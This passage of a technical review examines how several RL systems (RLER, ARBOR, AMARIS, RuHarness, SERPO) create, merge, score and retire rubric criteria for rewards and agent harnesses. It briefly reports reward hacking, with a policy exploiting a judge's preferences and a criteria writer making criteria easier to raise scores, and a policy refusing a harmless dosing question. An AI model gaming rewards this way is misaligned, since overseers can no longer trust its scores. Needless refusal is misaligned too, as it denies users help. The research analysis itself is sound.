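The permanent criteria also limit how far the reward can drift. If all criteria had equal weights, five permanent ones would still make up a third of the total weight at a visit with ten others. Because the permanent criteria stay the same, developers can also use them to compare checkpoints from different stages of training.

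However, like any list written in advance, the permanent criteria miss unforeseen faults. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on a single prompt. It asked for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. The only starting criterion was that the response should mention the first paper on the subject. Some responses consisted of Python code. In the run with evolving criteria, GPT-4.1 wrote negative criteria against irrelevant code, and such responses became less common than in the run with only the starting criterion.

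But once no response in a group contains the code, the filter deletes the criterion against it. RLER can't move a criterion from the buffer into the permanent set, so criteria for faults discovered during training are never protected from deletion. It also stores the criterion only for the prompt where the fault appeared. If the policy writes code for another prompt, GPT-4.1 has to detect the problem again.

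Because the starting criteria are permanent, any mistakes in them also remain. A language model with web search rated the facts in the search-based starting criteria as 97% correct, without lowering the score for claims it could not verify. If 56% of the criteria state a fact and 3% of those facts are wrong, about 1.7% of the criteria contain an error. With five criteria per prompt and errors spread at random, roughly one prompt in twelve would have a false permanent criterion. Throughout training, the reward would favour any response that repeated the false claim.

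The starting criteria also depend on when the system ran its search. When Shao and colleagues repeated 100 searches after a week, 6 of the top 10 results were the same on average, and searches repeated within a short time shared fewer than 8. A criterion that names the latest treatment or the best current model could go out of date during a 70-day run.

RLER has no good way to correct such an error. GPT-4.1 can propose a more accurate criterion, but its instructions discourage overlap with existing ones. Even if the correction enters the buffer, the false criterion still counts toward the reward, and only the correction can be removed. One remedy would be to allow a permanent criterion to be reworded while guaranteeing that its topic stays covered.

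A developer could therefore make only those requirements permanent that rarely become wrong, such as citing sources, and give criteria about specific facts a review date. The RLER experiments offer little guidance on this choice because none of them removed the permanent set or applied the filter to it. The argument for permanent criteria is based on how GRPO handles saturated criteria rather than on a measured gain.

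Permanent criteria also don't guarantee that a higher reward means better answers. Shao and colleagues ran RLER on Qwen3-8B without first training it to imitate research sessions. This model earned a higher training reward than the one that had the imitation training, but scored much lower on the outside tests. The researchers suggest that it may have exploited preferences of the training judge that the judges in the outside tests did not share. Within a single run, however, reward and test scores usually rose together.

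## ARBOR: one pool shared across all questions

RLER gives each prompt its own buffer, so a criterion learned on one prompt never helps with another. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shares one pool across all questions. The system trains search agents, which are language models that answer a question through a series of web searches. A typical question takes several steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then when that person died.

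A separate buffer for each question would have been useless here. Training ran for 60 steps with 32 questions per step, or 1,920 groups, and the training set held 2,000 questions. Most questions therefore came up about once, so there would have been no later chance to use what their buffers stored.

The agent's main reward is an F1 score, which measures how much the words in its answer overlap with those in the correct answer, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The agent makes a group of eight attempts, or trajectories, at each question, and it learns nothing from a group under GRPO if all eight earn the same reward. This happened in 41–48% of groups. ARBOR's criteria cover how the agent searched, so they can distinguish between trajectories that ended with the same answer.

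### Drafts and the outcome-correlation test

From each group, ARBOR picks the trajectories with the highest and lowest F1, plus the best one below the top score. Comparing the best with the worst reveals large mistakes, and comparing it with the second-best reveals subtler ones. Another language model, Qwen3-Plus, uses these comparisons to write up to three draft criteria, which must concern the search process because F1 already measures answer quality. ARBOR writes no drafts if all the trajectories are right or all are wrong, since there is no success to compare with a failure.

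Each draft then scores the group it came from. The judge compares trajectories in pairs, and each trajectory's score is its average over 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. ARBOR admits the draft if these scores have a variance of at least 0.05 and a correlation with F1 of at least 0. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is positive if trajectories that score higher on the draft tend to have better answers. With two right and two wrong answers, for example, four drafts might score as follows:

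| Draft | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Variance | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Confirms who the person is before looking up details" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.71 | Admitted |
| "Writes searches as full questions" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | Admitted |
| "Checks every fact twice" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.71 | Rejected |
| "Uses the search tool" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None | Rejected |

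The second draft enters the pool although it is unrelated to correctness. A threshold of 0 rejects only drafts that give worse answers higher scores, so an irrelevant draft has about an even chance of passing. The test is also easy to pass because the draft is used to score the same trajectories it was based on.

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier and stricter version that required a correlation above 0.2. In groups of eight, about a third of irrelevant criteria would pass this test. The system keeps no shared pool. Instead, the policy writes criteria for its own mathematical reasoning and earns a reward for the share that pass. The average correlation between the criteria and correct answers rose during training with this reward and stayed flat without it.

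Sheng and colleagues compared the full method with rewarding correct answers alone. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 34.8% to 37.5%, while a 4-billion-parameter model gained nothing. In another run, the criteria were the only reward, although the method still needed correct answers to decide which criteria counted. Accuracy rose in that run, whereas random rewards produced no improvement.

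A behaviour can also correlate with correct answers without causing them. An agent that has found the answer tends to stop searching, so "stops after two searches" may correlate with correctness, but rewarding it could teach the agent to give up early. To discourage this, ARBOR's prompts instruct the criteria writer to reward stopping only once the evidence has settled the question.

### What merging keeps and what it loses

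Once eight admitted drafts have accumulated, Qwen3-Plus reads them together with the criteria already in the shared pool, looks for recurring patterns, and writes one or two general criteria. A separate program converts each criterion's text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and rejects a new criterion if its embedding has a similarity above 0.9 to that of an existing criterion. ARBOR then deletes all the drafts, which don't affect the reward directly.

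Liu and colleagues give an example with three draft criteria from different questions. The first favours using the standard name of a person or thing in the first search. The second favours confirming the identity of the person or thing before looking up details such as a date of death. The third also puts identification first, but emphasises authoritative sources. Qwen3-Plus merged them into "Precise Entity-Attribute Targeting with Canonical Framing", which became the most used criterion.

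The merged criterion works for questions about films, battles or chemical compounds, which none of the drafts was written to cover. But it also combines behaviours that an agent can get right or wrong separately. An agent might use exactly the right name and still look up a date of death before checking which of two people it has found. A single score for the merged criterion doesn't show which behaviour went wrong.

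Merging removes all specific facts from the criteria, because the prompt calls for criteria that apply to any question. That is acceptable for ARBOR, since F1 checks the facts. It would be a serious loss for long answers with no answer key. More than half of DR Tulu's search-based criteria for such answers named a particular fact. A shared pool for these answers would need a second set of criteria specific to each prompt.

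Rare faults are also likely to be missed. If 2% of drafts describe a certain fault, the chance that a batch of eight contains two or more of them is only about 1%. Even at 10% of drafts, the chance is 19%. Qwen3-Plus could still write a criterion from a single draft, but its instructions favour recurring patterns, and because the drafts are deleted, evidence of a rare fault can't build up over several batches.

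The duplicate check has the same weakness as any comparison of wording. *SERPO* uses a stricter check, merging two criteria only if, among other conditions, their marks agree on at least 90% of the responses scored on both. As published, ARBOR requires only the drafts to pass the correlation test, so faults in a merged criterion appear only after it starts to affect the reward. ARBOR could also test the merged criterion on the trajectories behind its drafts.

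Repeated merging can do more damage. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examined agents that kept compressing their past experience into general lessons. The lessons became less useful over time, partly because the agents grouped dissimilar experiences together. Keeping the raw records instead was competitive. These memories were for carrying out tasks, so the finding applies to criteria only by analogy. ARBOR limits the risk by merging each draft once and never rewriting the result.

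### Why only two criteria count at a time

The shared pool holds at most six criteria, and the judge uses two of them to score each group. Using all six would triple the judge's work, and Liu and colleagues argue that it would also dilute the signal. One of the two is the criterion with the highest correlation with F1 over all its uses so far. The other rotates among the next strongest, starting with the one that has gone unused longest.

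Rotation matters because ARBOR updates a criterion's statistics only when the criterion is active. Without rotation, the statistics for the five others would go out of date. Staleness sampling addresses the same problem through random selection. If all five rotate, each scores every fifth group.

ARBOR uses these statistics to retire a criterion from the pool if its variance stays below 0.05 for more than five uses in a row, or if its cumulative correlation with F1 falls below 0. The variance rule needs at least six uses, which take six groups for the leading criterion and 30 groups, or about one training step, for one of five in rotation.

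Applying the correlation rule repeatedly makes it stricter. An irrelevant criterion's cumulative correlation drifts around zero and has only about an 18% chance of staying positive through ten informative groups. But a useful criterion with a true correlation of 0.2 will also show a negative correlation by chance in about one group in three, so without waiting for more data, the system could remove it after its first use.

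Later on, the cumulative figure changes slowly. If a criterion averages a correlation of 0.30 over 100 uses and then stops predicting correctness, 20 more uses lower the average only to about 0.25, so the criterion could stay in first place for some time. A correlation over recent uses would reflect the change sooner but would be noisier.

When the pool is full, a new criterion replaces the one with the lowest average variance among those used often enough to judge. This rule is close to RLER's ranking by standard deviation, so it can also keep a noisy criterion over a more useful one.

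### How much the criteria can change the reward

For each trajectory, ARBOR averages the scores on the two active criteria and subtracts the group mean. If the result is negative, ARBOR divides it by four, so that a weaker search lowers the reward only slightly. It then adds a tenth of the result to F1. A criterion therefore adds at most 0.05 to the reward and can't make a completely wrong answer beat a correct one.

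This small coefficient gives much less protection when every trajectory has the same F1. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, four trajectories score 0.75 on the criteria, and the other four score 0.25. The additions to the reward are +0.025 and −0.00625. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four answers had been right and four wrong.

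When every answer in a group has the same F1, the criteria alone determine which answers get more reward. These groups also can't be used to detect a bad criterion, because its scores can't correlate with a constant F1. ARBOR therefore assumes that a criterion that predicts success on some questions is also useful on questions the agent always fails.

### Does keeping criteria help?

Liu and colleagues trained models of three sizes and tested them on four sets of multi-step questions. The table gives average accuracy as judged by Qwen3-Plus. "Fixed list" means criteria written separately for each question from the question and its correct answer. "Used once" means criteria produced by ARBOR's comparisons between trajectories, with each criterion discarded after scoring its own group.

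| Model | GRPO alone | Fixed list | Used once | ARBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6 | 56.9 | 58.6 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.8 | 56.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 |

ARBOR gained 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 points over GRPO with Qwen3-Plus as the judge, the same model that judged trajectories during training. The gains were nearly the same, at 3.6, 4.0 and 1.9 points, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another developer, as the judge. Gains in exact matches with the correct answer were smaller, at 1.5 to 2.0 points.

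Discarding criteria after one use lowered scores by 1.0 point for the 4B model and by 2.6 and 2.7 points for the larger models. The 4B difference is weak evidence, since the four tests contain only 725 questions and the two 4B models had almost identical exact-match rates, 47.8% and 47.9%. The larger models' results are better evidence for keeping criteria.

But the comparison changes more than whether criteria are stored. ARBOR writes no drafts for groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, so only stored criteria can help there. The benefit might come mainly from covering these extra groups. Liu and colleagues also didn't test a version that stored the drafts without merging them, so the results don't show whether merging was necessary.

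Stored criteria gave a learning signal to 32–42% of the groups that would otherwise have had none. The share was 54–61% for groups where every answer was wrong and 18–31% for groups where every answer was correct. These figures show only that rewards now differed within a group, which would also happen if the judge picked winners at random. ARBOR's lead of 3.5 to 4.4 points over DAPO, a training method that leaves groups without a signal out of the update, is better evidence.

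Merging after 4, 8 or 16 drafts beat GRPO, with 8 doing best, but performance dropped at 32. Liu and colleagues suggest that the criteria then described an outdated policy. Another possible reason is that the prompt asks for only one or two criteria however many drafts it receives, so a merge of 32 drafts compresses four times as much as a merge of 8. The experiment can't separate the effect of delay from that of lost detail.

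The most used 20% of criteria accounted for 44% of all uses, and the top 5% for 20%, partly because the selection rule favours criteria with high correlations. The leading criterion also changed often, since the most used one scored only 101 groups, about 5% of the total, whereas one that led throughout would have scored nearly all of them. Most criteria don't stay in the pool for the whole run.

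ARBOR relies on the correct answer at almost every stage, using it to choose which trajectories to compare, which drafts to admit, which criterion to rank first and which ones to remove. For essays, human ratings could replace the correct answer, but it takes about 200 rated responses to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from zero. The same ratings could test every criterion in the pool, though the developer would have to collect new ones as the policy's writing changed.

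### AMARIS: storing diagnoses as well as criteria

ARBOR tracks a few statistics for each stored criterion, but these can't show why an earlier criterion failed. *AMARIS* keeps written evidence of such failures. One language model writes a report on each response, noting signs that the policy is gaming the criteria, flaws in the criteria and skills to work on next. Another summarises the reports for the whole step. Before changing the criteria, AMARIS reads the last four summaries and searches the archive ten times for similar problems and the results of earlier edits. It can then add, delete, reword, reweight, merge or split criteria, except for a few permanent ones.

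In one case, the policy refused to say whether someone who had missed a dose of amoxicillin should double the next one. The system then penalised refusals only when the question was harmless and the response offered no next step. It avoided a general penalty because the archive showed that an earlier one had led to overly direct answers on risky questions about doses.

*AMARIS* also gives an example of merging in which three criteria about the final answer, with weights of 1.2, 1.5 and 0.8, became one with their combined weight of 3.5. After the merge, a response could no longer earn separate rewards for repeating its answer under several headings, but a response that met only two of the three requirements got nothing for them.

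To test whether memory helped, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a shared set of criteria under four conditions. These are the means over seven tests of science, medicine, instruction following and writing:

| Criteria | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Initial list, never changed | 53.1 |
| Updated without memory | 53.2 |
| Final list from an AMARIS run, fixed from the start | 54.5 |
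| Updated with memory | 54.8 |

Updating the list without memory produced almost no gain. With memory, the system also reversed fewer of its own edits within eight steps, 75 instead of 118 across three runs. Most of the benefit came from the better final list, since using that list from the start recovered 86% of the gain.

AMARIS doesn't require a correct answer, although it uses one in its diagnoses when available. It also has no equivalent of the outcome-correlation test, so a convincing but mistaken diagnosis can change the reward. For example, when the policy had mastered a format requirement, the system cut the criterion's weight from 1.00 to 0.25 on the grounds that the full weight wasted training signal. Saturated criteria cancel out under GRPO, so the cut gained nothing while the policy kept to the format, and it would weaken the correction if the policy stopped doing so.

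The shared set stayed at about 23 active criteria on average, but its contents changed. Between the first and last fifth of training, the average number of safety criteria fell from 4.0 to 2.2, while the average number of criteria for optional extras, such as illustrative examples, rose from 1.1 to 6.6. The archive records the removed criteria, but the system isn't required to check whether the policy still meets them. It searches for an old criterion only after it detects a lapse that the criterion used to prevent.

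## RuHarness: probation, dormancy and return

AMARIS searches for a removed criterion only after it detects a lapse. RuHarness, which Chen and colleagues built for the experiment on frozen criteria described earlier, keeps checking some of the criteria it has set aside and restores one if the fault it checks for comes back.

RuHarness uses its criteria to guide edits to an agent's harness, not to train a model. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, define a harness as the external prompts, skills, memories and tools that shape how the agent works. Because the criteria are not part of a reward, the results are only indirect evidence about reward criteria, but the rules for moving criteria in and out of use could apply to any pool.

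### From failed runs to edits

In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and an automatic check determines whether each attempt, or run, succeeded. A language model writes a factual report on each run, including the step where progress stopped. A criteria writer then compares the reports on failed and successful runs. Its prompt also lists failures that no stored criterion flagged, so that it can write criteria to cover them, and criteria so broad that nearly every run violated them, so that it can make their wording more precise.

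Each criterion must describe something the agent does, not something it avoids. An agent that did nothing would comply with a ban on repeated searches, so the writer should instead require the agent to open a result within three searches.

A judge marks each run as violating the criterion, satisfying it, or giving it no occasion to apply, without being told whether the run succeeded. RuHarness ranks the criteria and passes the top ten to a planner, which uses them to propose edits to the harness. RuHarness adopts an edit only if it passes a test on separate validation tasks, so the criteria don't determine which edits are kept.

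On office-style tasks, for example, an early criterion was whether the agent had run the scripts it wrote, and the planner added a rule requiring the agent to run them. By round 4, the criteria covered whether the expected output file existed, and by round 8, whether the agent confirmed that a file existed before trying to read it.

### Five measures of a criterion

Suppose that the criterion "runs each script it writes and checks for errors" gets these marks on 60 runs:

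| | Violated | Satisfied | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 failed runs | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 successful runs | 5 | 20 | 5 |

Suppose also that three of the failed runs violate no other criterion, and that the most similar criterion flags 16 runs, 12 of them in common with this one. RuHarness calculates five measures:

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (D) | Violation rate in failed runs minus violation rate in successful runs, counting only applicable runs | 15/25 − 5/25 = 0.40 |
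| Coverage (C) | Share of all failed runs that violate the criterion | 15/30 = 0.50 |
| Predictive validity (P) | Failure rate of runs that violate the criterion minus failure rate of all applicable runs | 15/20 − 25/50 = 0.25 |
| Unique catches | Share of all failed runs that violate this criterion and no other | 3/30 = 0.10 |
| Overlap | Runs that violate both criteria divided by runs that violate either, for the most similar other criterion | 12/24 = 0.50 |

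Coverage here describes a single criterion, not the whole active set. The first three measures depend on whether runs succeeded, so they check the criterion against an external result. A criterion unrelated to success should have discrimination and predictive validity near zero, however evenly it splits the runs.

The overlap measure, Jaccard similarity, compares the runs two criteria flag, not their wording. It counts both successful and failed runs, so if two criteria catch the same ten failures but one also flags ten successful runs, their overlap is only 0.50. Measured on failures alone, the overlap would be 1, which would show that the criterion that also flags successes adds only false alarms.

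When two criteria are exact duplicates, the ranking can push both down instead of keeping one. Each has an overlap of 1 and no unique catches, because the other flags the same failures. Competitive fitness sharing penalizes duplicates less, since it splits the credit between them.

### Following a criterion through the four states

A new criterion must first pass an entry check. RuHarness rejects it if more than 80% of the marks are "not applicable", if no failed run violates it, or if more than 90% of runs violate it both overall and among successful runs. The script criterion passes easily. It then enters probation, from which these rules apply:

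| State | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | P is above 0 | Active |
| Probation | No run violates it for four rounds | Retired |
| Active | Fewer than 5% of runs violate it for three rounds | Dormant |
| Active | The share of "not applicable" marks shows a sustained rise for three rounds | Dormant |
| Active | P is below 0.10 for three rounds | Retired |
| Dormant | At least 15% of runs violate it | Active |
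| Dormant | It stays dormant for four rounds | Retired |

Only the ten best active criteria guide edits at any time. The script criterion has a P of 0.25, so it can become active in the same round that the writer proposes it. Its first test may therefore use the runs that inspired it, as with ARBOR's drafts.

Suppose the planner adds a rule about running scripts, and only two of the 60 runs (3%) violate the criterion in each of rounds 4, 5 and 6. The criterion then becomes dormant. The judge still marks it, but it no longer guides edits. If a later edit makes the agent careless and nine runs violate the criterion in round 8, the rate reaches 15% and the criterion becomes active again.

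The gap between 5% and 15% prevents a criterion from switching state whenever the rate moves slightly. But if eight runs violate the criterion in every round from then on, the rate stays at 13%, and RuHarness permanently retires the criterion after four dormant rounds. The rule ignores severity, so it would also retire a criterion against deleting a user's files if 13% of runs violated it. The check is then lost unless the writer proposes a similar criterion, which it might do if the resulting failures appear on its list of unflagged ones.

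Promotion is much easier than staying active. A criterion with a steady P of 0.05 becomes active, then permanently loses its place after three rounds. An irrelevant criterion has roughly an even chance of a positive P each round and can remain in probation as long as some runs violate it, so it has about an 88% chance of promotion within three rounds.

The later test removes many of these criteria. If 20 of 50 applicable runs violate an irrelevant criterion, and half of all runs fail, its P will stay below 0.10 for three given rounds about two-thirds of the time. For a useful criterion with a true P of 0.15, the chance is about 2%. Waiting for three rounds protects useful criteria better than ARBOR's rule, which can remove one after a single unlucky group.

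However, predictive validity penalises criteria that describe widespread faults. The definition is equivalent to:

P = (share of applicable runs that satisfy the criterion) × (failure rate of violating runs − failure rate of satisfying runs)

Suppose 80% of runs have a fault, and these runs fail 60% of the time compared with 30% for the others. P is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Unless an edit makes the fault less common within three rounds, RuHarness retires the criterion, even though the fault doubles the failure rate. Very hard tasks cause a similar problem, because P can't exceed the success rate among applicable runs. If only 8% of those runs succeed, P is below 0.10 for every criterion.

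### Ranking with few observations

To choose the ten criteria for the planner, RuHarness starts with a core value:

core value = D + 0.5C + P

The full score also accounts for unique catches and overlap. Ranking by these figures alone would favour criteria that look good because of a few lucky observations. For example, "checks that a file exists before reading it" might apply to only 12 of the 60 runs. If two of the five applicable failures violate it and none of the seven applicable successes do, its core value is 0.40 + 0.03 + 0.58, or about 1.02. The script criterion has far more evidence but scores lower, at 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.90.

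RuHarness therefore estimates how uncertain each score is. It adds 0.5 to each of the six counts in the criterion's table of marks, then draws 2,000 sets of underlying proportions from the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible different proportions are given those counts. For each draw, it recalculates D, C and P while keeping unique catches and overlap fixed. It then ranks the criterion by the 20th percentile of the resulting scores.

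On the core value alone, this lowers the script criterion to just under 0.7 and the file criterion to about 0.55, which reverses their order. The file criterion stays in the pool and can rise as evidence accumulates. This cautious ranking would be easy to apply to reward criteria whenever some responses have known outcomes, but it assumes that the runs are independent and the judge's marks are right.

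By this cautious estimate, 29.9% of the eligible criteria had a core value of zero or less, compared with 0.5% of those in use. The median was 0.215 for eligible criteria and 0.442 for those in use. Most of this difference follows from the selection rule, which ranks criteria by nearly the same score. A criterion with an estimate below zero is not necessarily useless, since it may just have too few observations.

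The ten criteria in use changed considerably over time. Chen and colleagues measured this turnover with Jaccard similarity between sets of criteria. If five of the ten change, the two sets share 5 of 15 distinct criteria, a similarity of 0.33. In the two settings they examined, similarity to the first set fell sharply in the early rounds and stayed low. Similarity between neighbouring rounds also fell at first, then rose and settled at a fairly high level. The comparison matched criteria by identification number, so a sharper version of an old criterion may have counted as new.

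Violations of a criterion barely changed in the first round after it entered the top ten, then declined over the following rounds. The decline was clear only when the system had adopted an edit. This supports the view that the criteria helped the planner, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the system adopted only edits that had already passed validation.

### What happened without each part

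Chen and colleagues tested the main parts of the system by removing them one at a time, using the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved, which are tasks the system never used to propose or select edits. The mean weights the five areas equally.

| Version | Information retrieval | Knowledge work | Software engineering | Code | Mathematics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
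| Full system | 30.8 | 52.0 | 63.9 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| Whole ranked pool in use | 30.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 67.4 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| No criteria | 23.1 | 44.0 | 52.8 | 65.1 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| First criteria frozen | 29.2 | 34.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 44.4 |

In every area, the full system did better than the versions with no criteria or frozen criteria. It solved 181 of the 337 tasks, compared with 168 for the version that used the whole pool, 156 for the one with no criteria and 151 for the one with frozen criteria. The agent with its original harness solved 153. Most of the loss from using the whole pool came from software engineering, which had only 36 test tasks.

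RuHarness does not test removing the dormant state, the cautious ranking or the overlap measure individually. The comparison with the whole pool supports limiting what the planner sees, but no separate evidence supports the thresholds for probation, dormancy and retirement.

Only the comparison with other methods uses repeated runs. On knowledge work, RuHarness averaged 50.0% over three runs, compared with 38.0% for the original agent and 47.3% for the best alternative, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. On software engineering with another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, it averaged 51.9%, compared with 45.4% for the best alternative.

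The choice of test may help both RuHarness and its competitors, because the tasks come from *EvoAgentBench* (2026), which links training and test tasks that require the same reusable abilities. Lessons from one set therefore have a good chance of helping with the other. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit when they evolved harnesses on one part of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and tried them on another. Average accuracy across three models was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Their method did not use RuHarness's criteria, but the result is a reason not to assume that harness improvements carry over to new tasks.

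### Were stale criteria worse than none?

The frozen version solved five fewer tasks than the version without criteria, a difference too small in single runs to show that stale criteria are harmful. It did better in information retrieval, software engineering and mathematics, and worse in knowledge work and code. The full system solved 30 more tasks than the frozen version, which is stronger evidence that changing the criteria helps.

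Chen and colleagues found a plausible reason for the poor result in knowledge work. As the agent changed, the frozen criteria in use caught a shrinking share of its failures, while the evolving criteria maintained high coverage in most rounds. But freezing the criteria did the most damage in knowledge work, and it isn't clear that coverage also fell in the three areas where frozen criteria beat having none.

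Freezing the first list also mixes the effect of the criteria's age with the effect of their quality. The first criteria may have been worse from the start, because the writer had seen fewer kinds of failure. A run that used the final criteria from the start would help separate the two effects. AMARIS included such a run, which recovered most of the gain from updating.

Results from other systems are mixed. *DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) also edited an agent's instructions without changing its weights. When the criteria writer's own instructions stayed fixed, the edited agent beat the unedited version in 14 of 15 comparisons across three models and five tests. But this writer produced new criteria for each question, so they could not go stale in quite the same way as a fixed list.

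*DecoEvo* also shows that updating the writer can be worse than keeping it fixed. When the system accepted changes that raised the agent's score under the writer's new criteria, the agent did worse than with the fixed writer in 13 of 15 cases. The writer could raise the score by making the criteria easier. The best version accepted changes that covered missing requirements or separated responses that the old criteria had scored equally, and it came first in all 15 comparisons. RuHarness avoids this problem by judging edits on task outcomes and ranking criteria by how well their violations predict failure.

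In *ARCO*, a study that trained model weights, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three fixed criteria per dataset with a learned scorer that used no written criteria. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, fixed criteria lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 39.8% to 38.0% for one model and from 35.2% to 35.0% for another. They mostly helped on the other two datasets. These criteria were generic from the start, so the comparison provides little evidence about how criteria age.

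Stale criteria may also cause less trouble in a GRPO reward than in RuHarness. A criterion that every run satisfies cancels out in GRPO, but in RuHarness it can still take one of the ten places in the planner's prompt and lead to an unnecessary edit.

The size of the effect may also depend on the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Lin and colleagues found that harness edits improved Qwen3-235B by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the smaller Qwen3-32B by at most 4.4 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 2.6. The smaller model often failed to load or follow the edited instructions, while the stronger one had less room to improve. With either of these two models, the difference between fresh and stale criteria might be much smaller than in the RuHarness ablations, which used one model.

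The short horizon matters most for the rule that retirement is permanent. Chen and colleagues' case studies extend to round 9. If a criterion became active in round 1 and almost no run violated it afterwards, it would become dormant after round 4 and retire after round 8, so its absence could affect only one round. If each training step counted as a round, four dormant rounds would cover only 0.1% of DR Tulu's 4,000-step run, less than the average time between two visits to the same prompt. A system for reward criteria would need to count opportunities to test a criterion instead of rounds, and could replace permanent retirement with occasional checks.

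## SERPO and EvoRubric: criteria judged by agreement with the pool

ARBOR and RuHarness can test a criterion against an outside result, such as a correct answer or a completed task. Open-ended questions, such as a pregnant woman's question about a persistent headache, have no such result. SERPO and EvoRubric train models on these questions without correct answers or human ratings, so they judge new criteria by comparing them with the system's own output. SERPO compares a new criterion with a stored ranking of responses, while EvoRubric compares a new list of criteria with other lists written by the same model.

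### How SERPO ranks its own responses

SERPO trains a model on the same questions it will later be tested on, but without access to the answers. It trains one copy of the model, the policy, and uses two frozen copies, one to write criteria and the other to judge responses.

Before training, the writer sees only the question and drafts three to eight criteria, which start with equal weights. Each time training returns to the question, SERPO goes through these steps:

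1. The policy writes eight responses, and the judge marks each one on every criterion. The mark is the probability that the judge gives to "true" rather than "false", so it can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. SERPO flips the marks on negative criteria, so a higher mark is always better.
2. SERPO ranks the responses by the weighted average of their marks. It picks three that are well separated and stores them as Good, Normal and Bad. It keeps the responses from the last three visits that produced such a set, up to nine in all.
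3. On every third visit, the writer reads the stored responses and proposes up to five new criteria.
4. SERPO calculates a utility for each criterion, which also becomes its weight in the reward.
5. If the pool has at least four criteria, the bottom quarter by utility each get a strike. SERPO deletes a criterion after strikes on three consecutive visits, and leaving the bottom quarter resets the count.

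The utility has two parts:

utility = spread × agreement

The spread is four times the variance of the criterion's marks on the stored responses, which makes its highest possible value 1. For the agreement, SERPO takes every pair of stored responses with different labels and checks which one the criterion favours:

agreement = (pairs in the stored order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

If the result is negative, SERPO replaces it with 0. The pool holds at most 15 criteria. Once it is full, a new criterion needs a utility above 0.05 and must beat the weakest existing criterion by more than 0.02.

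### A correct criterion that scores zero

The agreement term can cause lock-in. The existing criteria rank the responses, that ranking determines the utility of new criteria, and the criteria with the highest utility have the most influence on the next ranking.

The headache question shows how this could go wrong. A persistent headache late in pregnancy can be a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, so a good answer tells the woman to get checked the same day. Suppose that the pool starts with three criteria that favour comforting answers, and that SERPO has stored responses from one visit. Response X is long and reassuring. Y suggests calling a doctor if the headache continues. Z is short and urges a blood-pressure check today. The writer then proposes the criterion in the last row:

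| Criterion | X (Good) | Y (Normal) | Z (Bad) | Spread | Agreement | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reassures the reader" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
| "Suggests home remedies" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.43 |
| "Lists common causes" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Advises a blood-pressure check today" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |

The new criterion is the only one that favours the best response, and it has the second-highest spread. But it reverses all three pairs, so its agreement is (0 − 3)/3 = −1, which SERPO replaces with 0. The criterion ranks last of four and gets a strike. In a full pool, it would not have entered. SERPO gives it the minimum weight of 0.01, compared with a combined 1.30 for the other three, so it has less than 1% of the influence on the next ranking. If later responses follow the same pattern, the criterion gets two more strikes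 and SERPO deletes it. Meanwhile, training makes answers like X more common.

A criterion that penalises "alarming the reader by urging same-day care" would have a utility of 0.46, the second highest in the pool. The writer is shown the stored responses labelled GOOD, NORMAL and BAD and is asked what separates the better ones from the worse, so it may also be more likely to propose this criterion.

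No single ranking lasts long, since newer responses replace the stored ones. But the same criteria rank the replacements.

The rule also puts criteria that measure something new at a disadvantage, whereas a novelty archive favors them. With nine stored responses, a criterion unrelated to the stored order has an agreement of 0 about half the time and about 0.13 on average, while one that measures the same thing as the existing criteria can reach 1.

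Replacing negative values with 0 also discards useful information. An unrelated criterion should have an agreement near 0, whereas a value near −1 means the criterion and the pool consistently disagree, so one of them is probably wrong. A system could set such criteria aside for a person to check.

The example depends on a bad starting list. In *SERPO*'s case study of the same headache question, the first criteria already covered blood pressure and false reassurance. The response stored as Good recommended same-day care, and later criteria made the requirements more precise, for example by adding a urine test. When the ranking is roughly right, agreement with it is a useful filter, because an irrelevant criterion such as "uses at least three headings" will usually have low utility.

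### Evidence that SERPO's criteria improve

SERPO trained Qwen3-4B on 500 HealthBench questions. GPT-5.1 graded the final answers with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, which SERPO never uses, so the HealthBench score is an independent measure. Two other medical tests, MedQA and LLMEval-Med, were not used in training.

| Version | HealthBench | MedQA | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.30 | 53.81 | 59.82 |
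| Criteria never updated | 43.54 | 53.47 | 63.56 |
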